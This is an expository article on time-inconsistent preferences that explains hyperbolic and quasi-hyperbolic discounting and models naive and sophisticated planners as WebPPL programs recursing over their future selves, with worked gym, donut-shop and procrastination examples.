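# Time-inconsistent planners modelled as recursion over future selves

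## Why would an agent abandon its own plan?

Time inconsistency is a conflict between the plans a single agent makes at different times. The agent chooses the plan that looks best today, then later switches to another that looks better, even though its options are the same and it has learned nothing new. In a typical case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a person always intends to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to pay in, would rather spend the money on one more small indulgence. Economists and psychologists use the idea to explain procrastination, overspending and giving in to temptation. Some computer scientists and cognitive scientists also model such agents as short programs that plan by simulating their own later choices.

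The usual explanation of the switch lies in how the agent weighs rewards that are still to come.

### Discount functions

A discount function gives each reward a weight that depends on how far in the future it is. The weight on a reward t steps away is d(t), with d(0) = 1, so an immediate reward counts in full. The agent values a plan by multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results.

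Under exponential discounting, d(t) = δ^t with δ between 0 and 1, so every step of waiting multiplies the value by the same δ. Under hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the degree of impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so a day's wait reduces the value a good deal if it starts now and hardly at all if it starts in a year. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting imitates that shape with simpler algebra, using the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with β below 1. Collins points out in *Present bias* that the first step of delay then multiplies the value by βδ, while each later step multiplies it by δ.

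*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the hyperbolic case with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility and k = 1, so a reward t days away has weight 1/(1 + t). If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100. If the two sums are instead available on days 30 and 31, the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day.

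Setting 100/(1 + t) equal to 110/(2 + t) gives t = 9, where both rewards are worth exactly 10. So an agent that looks ahead on day 0 plans to take the $110 and keeps to that plan through day 20. It is indifferent on day 21, prefers the $100 from day 22, and takes it on day 30. This change in how the agent ranks two dated rewards, caused only by the passing of time, is called a preference reversal.

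An exponential agent never abandons its own plan, however impatient it is. When it chooses between $100 at time t and $110 at time t+1, its value for the later sum divided by its value for the earlier one is 110δ^(t+1)/100δ^t = 1.1δ, which does not depend on t. With δ = 0.95 the ratio is 1.045, so the agent waits for the $110 whether the money is a day or a decade off. With δ = 0.9 the ratio is 0.99, so it always takes the $100.

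The ratio of neighbouring weights, d(t+1)/d(t), is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one extra day of waiting. The agent waits for the $110 when this ratio exceeds 100/110, or about 0.909.

| Days until the $100 | Exponential, δ = 0.95 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.99 |
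| 30 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The hyperbolic agent moves gradually towards reversing its plan over weeks, whereas even on the day before the first payment the quasi-hyperbolic agent still plans to wait, and it changes its mind when the $100 becomes immediate.

Hyperbolic discounting can cause a reversal, but does not always do so. An agent with discount rate k values the two rewards equally when the $100 is t = 10 − 1/k days away. An agent with k = 0.5 therefore switches when the $100 is 8 days away, while one with k below 0.1 never switches, because it prefers to wait even when the $100 is available immediately. If the later reward were $250, an agent with k = 1 would always wait, since 250/2 is more than 100. Reversals occur only when the two rewards are close enough in value for the steep part of the discount curve to change the preference formed on the flat part.

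The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that the discount curves of a small early reward and a larger late one often cross in humans and other animals, though choices that fit this pattern can also have causes other than hyperbolic preferences.

### Why only exponential weights keep a plan

The general result predates the hyperbolic formula's popularity in economics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and is free to reconsider at every moment. Strotz proved that this consumer will keep confirming the original plan, whatever the options, only when d(t) = δ^t, up to a constant factor on all the weights, which changes no choice.

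The best plan depends on the relative weights of different dates. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, but raising the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 makes it worth moving some consumption to 1958. In Strotz's example, a consumer in 1956 divides consumption between those two years. They are then one and two years away, so their relative weight is d(2)/d(1). In 1957 they are zero and one year away, so the relative weight is d(1)/d(0). The consumer will keep to the 1956 plan only if the two ratios are equal. The same must hold for every pair of neighbouring dates, so d(t+1)/d(t) must equal a constant δ, which gives d(t) = d(0)δ^t. The hyperbola with k = 1 fails at the first comparison, since d(1)/d(0) is 1/2 and d(2)/d(1) is 2/3.

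The argument applies only to weights that depend on the distance between the reward and the moment of evaluation. Strotz contrasted these with weights attached to a calendar date, as when someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. Date-based weights can take any shape without causing a reversal, because they don't change as the date approaches. An agent could value day t at 1/(1 + t) and still stick to its plans, as long as it always counted t from the same 1 January. If it counted from the current day instead, its preferences could reverse.

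Strotz described the person who rejects yesterday's plan as "a different person with a new discount function", and wrote that over time the individual is an infinity of individuals. He compared them to brothers who live off an estate. The oldest surviving brother controls each year's proceeds, and he cares about all the brothers, but not equally. Everyone knows that one brother will die each year, the oldest first. The brother in charge can foresee that his successor will divide the money differently, so he might tie it up in a trust or spend heavily on his favourites while he still can.

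Later writers call the agent at one moment a "self". Each self has the preferences of its moment and controls only what the agent does then. The term need not imply anything about personal identity. In the $100 case, the day-0 self and the day-30 self value money the same way and remember the same past. They differ only in the day from which they measure delays, but this is enough to make them prefer opposite options in the same choice, which the day-30 self gets to make. Economists call the day-0 self sophisticated if it foresees this and naive if it doesn't.

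### States, acts and policies

Reasoning precisely about selves requires a description of the situations they face. In the standard description, which Evans and colleagues use, a state is everything about the situation that matters for what comes next. In each state the agent has a set of possible acts. A utility function assigns a number to each act in each state, and a transition function gives the next state, either with certainty or with probabilities. For example, a person may buy a gym membership or not, and will later exercise or go home. Deciding about the membership is one state, and standing in the changing room with a paid-up card is another. Buying the membership leads from the first state towards the second.

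An act is one choice in one situation, while a policy assigns a choice to every situation. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues (2018), uses a hiker on a slippery path to show how a policy differs from an everyday plan. She intends to take the long, safe way round, and on most days she does. But one step in ten may carry her sideways, and her policy includes what she would do if she slid onto the short path above the steep hill. Likewise, a policy for the gym problem covers the evening in the changing room even if it tells the person never to buy a membership. The value of a present act depends on the acts that would follow it. The utility of buying the membership is the utility of paying the price plus the expected utility of whatever the buyer does next, so the buyer cannot calculate it without assuming something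 about those later acts.

One more ingredient is noise. Real people do not always pick their best option, and models of them usually allow for this with softmax choice, in which the probability of an act a in a state s grows with its expected utility EU:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the probabilities must sum to 1. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random. As α grows, it gets closer to always taking the best act.

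Softmax errors and time inconsistency are different faults. *Modeling Agents* describes a smoker, Fred, who knows the risks and has tried several times to quit, yet still smokes every day. Random slips would not be so regular. Likewise, the hyperbolic agent takes the immediate $100 more reliably as α rises, because it values the $100 at 100 and the later $110 at only 55. When both rewards are about a month away, hyperbolic discounting shrinks their values to 3.23 and 3.44, and at α = 1 an agent choosing between them today would pick the $110 only about 55 per cent of the time. The model therefore needs a high α to show both the plan and its reversal clearly.

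### A choice written as a program

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also make random choices, so it may return different results each time it runs. DIPPL, an online textbook from the makers of WebPPL, treats the meaning of such a program as a distribution over its possible runs, which gives a distribution over the values it returns. WebPPL is a small language built on part of JavaScript. It has no loops, so programmers write repetition as functions that call themselves. This style suits models of agents who reason about their own future.

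Agent models need only three operations beyond ordinary code. The first draws a sample from a distribution. The second, `factor`, adds a number to the logarithm of the current run's probability, which makes that run more or less likely relative to the others. The third, `Infer`, computes the distribution of a whole program's result, taking the factors into account. DIPPL stresses that `factor` works only inside an inference that compares runs and produces an error elsewhere.

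*Modeling Agents* has a one-step problem that uses all of them. Tom chooses between a French and an Italian restaurant. A bad meal is worth −10 to him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The French restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and the Italian with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Here is a compact version in WebPPL.

```
var alpha = 1;
var odds = { french: [0.05, 0.9, 0.05], italian: [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] };

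var mealUtility = function(act) {
  return categorical({ vs: [-10, 6, 8], ps: odds[act] });
};

var expectedUtility = function(act) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model: function() { return mealUtility(act); } }));
};

var choice = Infer({ model: function() {
  var act = uniformDraw(['french', 'italian']);
  factor(alpha * expectedUtility(act));
  return act;
} });
```

`uniformDraw` picks a restaurant at random, so there are two possible runs, each with probability 1/2. The next line weights each run by e raised to the expected utility of the restaurant drawn, which is 5.3 for the French and 3.2 for the Italian. The French run gets weight 0.5 × e^5.3, about 100.2, and the Italian run gets 0.5 × e^3.2, about 12.3. `Infer` divides each weight by their sum and returns 0.89 for French and 0.11 for Italian, exactly the softmax probabilities at α = 1. The random draw is therefore not part of Tom's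 psychology, since it only lists the options and the factor determines how likely he is to choose each one.

`Infer` can compute its answer in several ways, described on the *Methods* page of WebPPL's documentation. Enumeration goes through every possible run and is exact for a problem as small as this one. Other methods estimate the answer from random samples. One of these, forward sampling, ignores factors, so under it Tom would go to each restaurant half the time.

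The program nests one inference inside another. For each restaurant in the outer inference, the inner one computes the distribution of meals there, and `expectation` reduces it to a single number, the only result passed to the outer inference. This separates what Tom controls from what he only predicts. Suppose the program instead drew a restaurant and a meal together in a single inference and weighted each run by the utility of that meal. Runs with a spectacular dinner would get a weight of e^8, and since the Italian place serves more of those, Tom would now choose it about 62 per cent of the time. The flattened program in effect treats the meal as something Tom can choose along with the restaurant.

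The inner inference can also predict a person's choice. In another example from *Modeling Agents*, Alice and Bob have lost their phones and hope to meet at one of two bars. By habit, each would go to the popular bar 55 per cent of the time. Alice's program samples a bar for herself, samples one for Bob from the program that describes him, and discards the runs in which the two differ. Her probability of going to the popular bar rises to about 60 per cent. In the same way, a planner can sample from a program that describes its own later self. That inner program also needs a discount function, which can be either today's or the later self's own.

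## How is such an agent written as a program that simulates itself?

A planner that samples from a program for its later self is in much the same position as Alice predicting which bar Bob will choose. *Modeling Agents* compares this to game theory because the agent has to coordinate with another decision maker, its own future self.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program of this kind for hyperbolic discounters, and the textbook builds up to it through simpler agents. In its announcement of the textbook, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford described the aim as richer models of human planning that capture biases and limited rationality. Readers can edit and run the WebPPL code in a browser.

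### A choice rule with a delay

An agent that does not discount at all needs only two formulas, the softmax rule and one that defines expected utility in terms of itself:

EU(a; s) = U(s, a) + E[EU(a′; s′)]

U(s, a) is the utility of the present act. E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from the transition function, and the next act a′, drawn from the agent's own choice rule in s′. The choice rule therefore depends on expected utilities, which depend on the choice rule one step later. This recursion stops as long as the problem ends, because each round moves one step closer to the last choice.

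To add hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues give both formulas an extra argument d, the delay, which they describe in their conference slides as how far in the future the act would take place.

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

The present act has weight 1/(1 + kd), and everything after it is one step further away. The two kinds of planner differ in how they predict a′. The naive planner draws a′ from C(a′; s′, d + 1), so it imagines its later self still measuring every delay from today, with today's preferences in tomorrow's situation. The sophisticated planner draws a′ from C(a′; s′, 0), so it imagines a later self that measures delays from its own present, as its real later self will.

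When either agent acts, the delay is 0 because the act is happening now. The real later self will also choose at delay 0, so only the sophisticated planner predicts its choice correctly. The two planners differ only in the delay they use when simulating that later self.

### The gym problem and the program

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a problem small enough to trace by hand. A person at the front desk of a gym can buy a membership, with utility −1, or go home, with utility 0. After buying, the person enters the gym and can exercise, with utility −16, or go home, with utility 0. After exercising, the only possible act is to enjoy the benefits, with utility 30. Going home from either place ends the problem. Each act takes one step, and a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t), so k =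 1.

Evans and colleagues printed a program for the naive planner. The version below keeps its two functions, `agent` and `expUtility`, and adds the gym problem and a switch that makes the planner sophisticated.

```
var alpha = 1;
var k = 1;
var sophisticated = false;

var acts = {
  desk: ['buy', 'goHome'],
  gym: ['exercise', 'goHome'],
  after: ['enjoy'],
  end: ['stop']
};
var utility = { buy: -1, exercise: -16, enjoy: 30, goHome: 0 };
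var leadsTo = { buy: 'gym', exercise: 'after', enjoy: 'end', goHome: 'end' };

var agent = function(state, delay) {
  return Infer({ model: function() {
    var act = uniformDraw(acts[state]);
    factor(alpha * expUtility(state, act, delay));
    return act;
  } });
};

var expUtility = function(state, act, delay) {
  if (state === 'end') {
    return 0;
  } else {
    var now = utility[act] / (1 + k * delay);
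    var later = expectation(Infer({ model: function() {
      var nextState = leadsTo[act];
      var simulatedDelay = sophisticated ? 0 : delay + 1;
      var nextAct = sample(agent(nextState, simulatedDelay));
      return expUtility(nextState, nextAct, delay + 1);
    } }));
    return now + later;
  }
};
```

`agent` implements the softmax rule, and its three lines work as they did in Tom's program. It returns a distribution over the acts available in the state.

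`expUtility` returns the value of one act in one state at one delay, or 0 if the problem is already over. Otherwise, `now` holds the utility of the act itself, divided by 1 + k × delay, and `later` holds the average value of what follows, computed in four lines. `nextState` looks up where the act leads. If transitions were random, this line would sample the next state, and the surrounding inference would average over the possibilities. `simulatedDelay` is 0 for the sophisticated planner and `delay + 1` for the naive one. `nextAct` samples an act from `agent` itself, called with the next state and `simulatedDelay`. The fourth line calls `expUtility` again to compute the value of the predicted act and whatever comes after it.

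That last call uses `delay + 1` for both planners. `simulatedDelay` determines the later self's predicted action, while `delay + 1` determines how much the present self cares about the outcome. The sophisticated planner therefore uses the later self's preferences to predict the action, but its own to evaluate it. If the last call also used 0, rewards would not lose value with distance. Exercising would then be worth −16 + 30 = 14, and the program would describe a perfectly patient person who buys the membership and uses it.

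A third function makes the agent live through the problem.

```
var run = function(state) {
  if (state === 'end') {
    return [];
  } else {
    var act = sample(agent(state, 0));
    return [act].concat(run(leadsTo[act]));
  }
};
```

`run('desk')` returns the list of acts the person takes. Like `expUtility`, it chooses an act, moves to the next state and repeats. *Modeling Agents* distinguishes the two by calling the simulation inside `expUtility` subjective. For an agent with no bias and a correct picture of the world, the subjective simulation matches what actually happens. For the naive planner it doesn't, because `run` always calls `agent` at delay 0. A person who has reached the gym is at delay 0 there, however long ago the purchase was.

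### Tracing both planners without noise

When α is very large, both planners' calculations fit in a small table. Each entry is the value of an act at the given delay, including the value of everything that follows it.

| State and act | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exercise: enjoy | 30 | 30/2 = 15 | 30/3 = 10 |
| In the gym: exercise | −16 + 15 = −1 | −16/2 + 10 = 2 | |
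| In the gym: go home | 0 | 0 | |

A person at the desk values exercising at 2, but one step later, in the gym, the same person values it at −1, which is the preference reversal.

At the desk, the naive planner values buying a membership by starting with the price, −1, and simulating itself in the gym at delay 1. There, exercise is worth 2 and going home is worth 0, so it predicts that it will exercise. Buying is therefore worth −1 + 2 = 1 and going home is worth 0, so it buys. `run` then calls `agent` in the gym at delay 0. Exercise is now worth −1 and going home is still worth 0, so the planner goes home without using the membership it bought.

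The sophisticated planner at the desk also starts with −1, but it simulates itself in the gym at delay 0. Exercise is worth −1 there, so it predicts that it will go home. Going home is also worth 0 at delay 1, so buying is worth −1 in total, and the planner goes straight home without paying.

Foresight changed only the choice at the desk. A sophisticated planner given a free membership and left in the changing room would go home, as the naive planner does, because both would make the same call, `agent('gym', 0)`. Evans and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent avoids tempting states when it can and chooses inconsistently when it can't. Neither planner carries out the plan worth 1 from the desk, though a resolute planner would.

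Skalse and Abate reach the same two outcomes from definitions that don't mention simulation. They call a policy naive if, in every situation, it takes an act from some policy that is best from then on by the agent's preferences at that moment. They call a policy sophisticated if every act it takes is best given that the same policy will choose all later acts. Their counterpart to the delay is a value function that discounts as though the agent were starting at time n. The naive program satisfies their definition of naive because all its simulated selves count delay from the same day. The selves therefore don't conflict, and planning becomes an ordinary search for the best sequence of acts.

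They also prove that the naive and sophisticated policies are the same under exponential discounting, because the agent's preferences never reverse. With δ = 0.6, for instance, exercise is worth −16 + 18 = 2 in the gym and 1.2 from the desk. Both planners value buying at 0.2, and they buy and then exercise.

Changing the line that computes `now` gives an agent with any other discount function. Skalse and Abate mention bounded planning, which counts rewards up to n steps away in full and ignores later ones. With n = 1, the preference reversal in the gym problem runs the other way. A person at the desk counts the 16 units of effort but not the 30 units of benefit, so exercise looks like a loss and neither planner buys. Inside the gym, the benefit is only one step away, so exercise is worth 14 and anyone who got there would train.

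### The same problem with noise

When α = 1, exercising has weight e^−1, or 0.37, inside the gym at delay 0, and going home has weight e^0, or 1. Both planners therefore exercise with probability 0.37/1.37 = 0.27.

The naive planner predicts the choice at delay 1, where exercise is worth 2. It forecasts that it will exercise with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 7.39/8.39 = 0.88. Buying is then worth −1 + 0.88 × 2 = 0.76, so the planner buys with probability e^0.76/(e^0.76 + 1) = 2.14/3.14 = 0.68.

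The sophisticated planner uses the true probability, 0.27, so it values buying at −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46. It buys with probability e^−0.46/(e^−0.46 + 1) = 0.63/1.63 = 0.39.

The probability of each course of events is the product of the probabilities of its choices. The naive planner expects a 60 per cent chance that it will buy a membership and then exercise, but it does so only 18 per cent of the time. Half the time it buys and goes home. The sophisticated planner buys and goes home 28 per cent of the time, and buys and exercises 10 per cent of the time. With this much noise, the sophisticated planner also wastes money fairly often, so a single unused membership is weak evidence about which kind of planner someone is.

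Noise lowers the value the naive planner assigns to buying from 1 to 0.76, and raises the value the sophisticated planner assigns to it from −1 to −0.46. The naive planner thinks its later self will want to exercise, so an error would mean a missed session. The sophisticated planner thinks its later self will want to go home, so an error would mean an accidental workout, which the self at the desk would welcome.

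| α | Chance of exercising once inside | Naive planner's forecast of that chance | Naive planner buys | Sophisticated planner buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.007 | over 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

As α grows, the naive planner's choices get more reliable and its forecast gets worse.

Skalse and Abate's agents also choose by softmax, but they forecast their later choices as if those choices had no noise. Buying is then worth exactly 1 to the naive planner and −1 to the sophisticated one, so at α = 1 they buy with probability 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.68 and 0.39. The sophisticated planner is certain that it will go home from the gym, although it will exercise about a quarter of the time. The planner of Evans and colleagues accounts for its later mistakes as well as its later preferences, so it fits the word "sophisticated"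 better. Skalse and Abate did not test which model describes people more accurately, and the two versions become indistinguishable when α is large.

In the naive program of Evans and colleagues, the forecast chance of exercising depends on how far away the choice is, because discounting shrinks the differences that softmax responds to, as it did with the two payments a month away. From one step away, the naive planner gives itself a 0.88 chance of exercising. From ten steps away, exercise is worth only 1.05 and the forecast falls to 0.74. From a hundred steps away, exercise is worth 0.14 and the forecast is 0.53, close to an even chance. The sophisticated planner's forecast is 0.27 at every distance.

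This affects even agents with consistent preferences. In the exponential example with δ = 0.6 and α = 1, a person in the gym exercises with probability 0.88, but the naive program forecasts 0.77 because it applies softmax to a value of 1.2 instead of 2. The naive planner's forecasts contain two errors, one about what the later self will prefer and one about how noisily it will choose. Time inconsistency causes only the first. To study that error alone, a modeller can use a large α or the noise-free forecasts of Skalse and Abate.

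### Where the recursion stops, and how to make it fast

`agent` calls `expUtility`, which calls `agent` again. Without the base case, which returns 0 in the final state, the calls would never end. All the other values build on this base case. To compute the value of buying, the program first needs the value of exercising, which in turn requires the value of enjoying the benefits.

The base case can go in different places, and its position affects where the program has to assign utility. The program of Evans and colleagues checks for a final state first and gives that state no utility, so any reward must belong to an action taken before it. The restaurant examples in *Modeling Agents* compute the utility first and then check whether the agent stops there, so a meal at the last stop counts. Another example in the textbook has no final state. It passes the number of remaining steps as an argument,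 reduces it by one at each call, and stops when none are left. All of these programs rely on the problem having a last step, and a problem that goes on forever has no base case and needs other methods.

A program with a base case will finish, but it may take far too long. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers. At each step it can move left, stay, or move right, and it gains utility only at 3. To value one act, the program must value each of the three possible next acts twice, once in `agent` to predict which the later self will choose, and again in `expUtility` to average over that prediction. Each extra step of planning therefore multiplies the work by about six. Choosing the first of four moves takes 777 calls to `expUtility`, and choosing the first of seven takes 167,961.

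Most of those calls repeat earlier ones. The textbook points out that the agent can be back at 0 after two steps in three ways, by staying twice or by stepping to either side and returning. The program recomputes the same future each time. With seven moves left, there are only 147 different combinations of position, time left and act.

The remedy is to store each result the first time and look it up afterwards, a technique that programmers call caching or memoisation. In WebPPL it takes one wrapper around each function:

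```
var agent = dp.cache(function(state, delay) { /* as before */ });
var expUtility = dp.cache(function(state, act, delay) { /* as before */ });
```

`dp.cache` keeps a table with one entry for each combination of arguments. The table for `expUtility` has at most one entry per state, act and delay, so its size is at most the number of states times acts times delays, and the running time grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Storing results also helps when researchers use the model to infer preferences from observed choices. Evans and colleagues did this by exact enumeration with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to its smaller parts.

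If an agent doesn't discount, its cache can ignore delay, because an act in a given state always has the same value. A hyperbolic discounter's cache must store a separate value for each delay. For example, exercising in the gym is worth 2 at delay 1 and −1 at delay 0. If the cache ignored delay, a naive planner would store the 2 while planning at the desk, reuse it at the gym, and exercise, so the bug would make it behave like a resolute planner.

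The two planners fill the table in different orders. At the desk, the naive planner computes the gym's values at delay 1 and the value of enjoying the benefits at delay 2. It computes the delay-0 entries only when it has to choose in the gym, and then finds that exercise is worth −1. The sophisticated planner computes the gym's delay-0 entries first, to forecast its choice there, and then the delay-1 entries, to value that choice. It has computed every entry it needs before its first choice, so in the gym it only looks up the answer.

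### An agent that is unsure of the state

So far the agent has known exactly where it stands. Evans and colleagues extend the model to an agent that has only a belief p(s), a probability for each state that might be the true one. It also receives an observation o and updates by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

The choice rule and the expected utility now take the belief and the observation as arguments in place of the state.

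C(a; p(s), o, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; p(s), o, d))

EU(a; p(s), o, d) = E[U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; p(s | o), o′, d + 1)]]

The outer average runs over the states the agent thinks possible after seeing o. For each state, the program computes the discounted utility of the act, moves to a next state, and draws the observation o′ that the later self would receive there. Both planners then predict the later act a′ by simulating the belief and preferences that self would have. The naive planner does this at delay d + 1 and the sophisticated planner at delay 0, as before.

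Changing the gym problem shows what this adds. Suppose classes are either hard, with exercise at −16, or easy, with exercise at −8. The person at the desk thinks the two are equally likely, and members can find out which it is from a notice inside the gym. There is again no noise.

- If the notice announces easy classes, exercise in the gym is worth −8 + 15 = 7, and the person stays. From the desk, that outcome is worth −4 + 10 = 6.
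- If it announces hard classes, the person goes home, as in the original problem.

The sophisticated planner foresees this and values buying at −1 + ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 2. The naive planner expects to exercise in both cases and values buying at −1 + ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 3, so both planners buy.

Without the notice, a member in the gym can only go by the average effort, −12, so exercise is worth −12 + 15 = 3 and the person always stays. Buying is worth −1 − 6 + 10 = 3 to both planners. The notice lowers this value to 2 for the sophisticated planner, because its later self would use the information to skip the hard classes, so this planner would rather not have it. The naive planner is indifferent to the notice. An agent with consistent preferences could never lose by reading a free notice, since its later self would use the information as its earlier self wished.

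Uncertainty makes the computation much harder, because the cached table needs entries for beliefs instead of states, and a small problem can produce an enormous number of beliefs. *Modeling Agents* warns that some such problems are easy to describe but impossible to solve exactly in practice, even with dynamic programming. To keep the beliefs manageable, its programs split the state into a manifest part that the agent always sees, such as its location, and a latent part that it has to learn about, such as the quality of each restaurant.

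The textbook also uses the delay to model another kind of mistaken self-prediction, in an "update-myopic" agent that assumes it will stop learning after a fixed number of steps. The simulated later self updates on its observations while the delay is below this cutoff and ignores them beyond it. The real agent keeps learning, so, like the naive planner, it mispredicts its own future. In the textbook's example, someone looking for a good restaurant in a foreign city is a few blocks from two restaurants, one great and one bad, and a look through the window would be enough to tell which is which. An agent with a short cutoff assumes that it would be unable to tell them apart on arrival, so it may settle for a decent place that it already knows, even though it would have recognised the great restaurant if it had gone there.

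## When does foreseeing one's own choices help, and when does it hurt?

In the gym problem, foresight saved the sophisticated planner the price of a membership it would never have used. In other problems, foresight has a much larger effect, and sometimes it leaves the planner worse off.

### A donut shop on the way to the café

Evans and colleagues model a person walking through a grid of streets to a place to eat. Alice and Beth have similar preferences. From a distance, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a donut store, but the short route to the café goes past a donut store. Alice is naive, so she takes the short route and goes into the donut store when she gets close to it. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store and eats at the café.

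Suppose that a donut is worth 10, the café is worth 25, walking costs nothing and k = 1. The café is 9 steps away by the short route and 11 by the long one. The donut store on the short route is 5 steps away, and another branch is 4 steps away in a different direction. From the start, the values are:

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Café, short route | 9 | 25/10 = 2.5 |
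| Café, long route | 11 | 25/12 = 2.08 |
| Donut store in the other direction | 4 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Donut store on the short route | 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 |

Alice sets off for the café by the short route because it has the highest value, 2.5. One step from the donut store, the donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café, still 5 steps away, is worth 25/6 = 4.17, so she goes in. Beth simulates that moment before she leaves and concludes that the short route would lead to a donut, worth 1.67 from where she starts, so her best option is the long route, worth 2.08.

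If there is no long route, Beth has to choose between the two donut stores and goes straight to the closer one. She eats the same meal as Alice, one step sooner. If the café were worth 31, it would be worth 31/6 ≈ 5.17 from the donut store's door, slightly more than the donut. Beth would then correctly predict that she can resist, and both she and Alice would take the short route. As in the gym problem, foresight affects only the choices Beth makes before she reaches the temptation.

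### A chore that gets harder every week

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) studied a simpler situation in which a person must do something exactly once. Each week they either do it or wait, and they cannot commit to a later date. The examples below use quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so anything in the present week counts in full and anything in any later week counts half.

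Suppose a student has four weeks to write a term paper. The effort would be 3 in week 1, 5 in week 2, 8 in week 3 and 13 in week 4, because the student gets busier as the deadline approaches. The reward comes later and is the same whichever week the student chooses, so only the effort matters. A student with consistent preferences writes the paper in week 1.

The table shows what each biased planner thinks it will cost to wait, as felt in the week of the decision.

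| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, naive forecast | Cost of waiting, sophisticated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5/2 = 2.5 (write in week 2) | 5/2 = 2.5 (write in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 8/2 = 4 (write in week 3) | 13/2 = 6.5 (write in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 (write in week 4) | 13/2 = 6.5 (write in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must write | must write |

The naive student always believes that next week's self will have no bias and will do the work. In week 1 the student compares 3 with 2.5 and waits, in week 2 compares 5 with 4 and waits, and in week 3 compares 8 with 6.5 and waits. The student finally writes the paper in week 4, at a cost of 13.

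The sophisticated student works backwards. In week 4 the student must write the paper. In week 3 the student would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting in week 2 therefore means writing the paper in week 4, which feels like 6.5, so the student would write it in week 2, because 5 is less than 6.5. In week 1, waiting means writing the paper in week 2, which feels like 2.5 compared with 3 for writing it now, so the student waits and writes it in week 2.

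Both students have the same preferences in week 2, but the naive one thinks waiting will cost 4 when it will cost 6.5. Foresight helps here because the sophisticated student knows the true cost of delay. It doesn't remove the bias, so the sophisticated student still incurs a cost of 5 when 3 was available.

The sophisticated strategy looks odd when written out in full: wait, write, wait, write. In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) shows that if the cost grows by half every week, a sophisticated person acts in week 2 when the number of weeks is even and in week 1 when it is odd. Adding a week to a distant deadline can therefore change what the person does today. Sarver suggests that the strangeness comes partly from assuming perfect backward reasoning and partly from assuming a fixed deadline and no uncertainty. Models with random costs and no final week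 give a more plausible rule, in which the person acts whenever the cost falls below a threshold.

A sophisticated person can even act too early. Another example has three weeks, with delayed rewards of 12, 18 and 18 and costs of 3, 8 and 13. A consistent person acts in week 2, for a net gain of 10. The sophisticated person, who halves future amounts, foresees that in week 2 waiting will look better (9 − 6.5 = 2.5) than acting (9 − 8 = 1). Acting in week 1 is worth 6 − 3 = 3, more than the 2.5 from waiting, so the person acts then and gains 9. The naive person waits until week 3 and gains 5.

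Naivety can do a lot of harm even when the bias is small. Suppose β = 0.9, a chore takes 1 unit of effort in week 1 and 10 per cent more each week after that, and the deadline is week 53. Doing the chore next week always seems slightly easier than doing it now, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The naive person therefore puts it off 52 times and spends about 142 units of effort, while the sophisticated person does it in week 1 and spends 1.

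### A treat that gets better every week

Now suppose the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 are the pleasure a person would get from seeing a film in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the person can go only once. The pleasure is immediate and there is no cost. A person with consistent preferences waits until week 4.

| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, naive forecast | Value of waiting, sophisticated forecast |
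|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13/2 = 6.5 (go in week 4) | 5/2 = 2.5 (go in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 13/2 = 6.5 (go in week 4) | 8/2 = 4 (go in week 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 13/2 = 6.5 (go in week 4) | 13/2 = 6.5 (go in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | must go | must go |

The naive person expects to hold out until week 4. This belief makes waiting attractive in weeks 1 and 2, but in week 3 going to the film is worth 8 and waiting is worth only 6.5, so the person goes.

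The sophisticated person also knows that the week-3 self will go. Waiting in week 2 is therefore worth only 4, so the week-2 self would take the 5. Waiting in week 1 is then worth only 2.5, so the person goes in week 1 and gets 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this unwinding to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where players betray each other at the start because they expect betrayal at the end.

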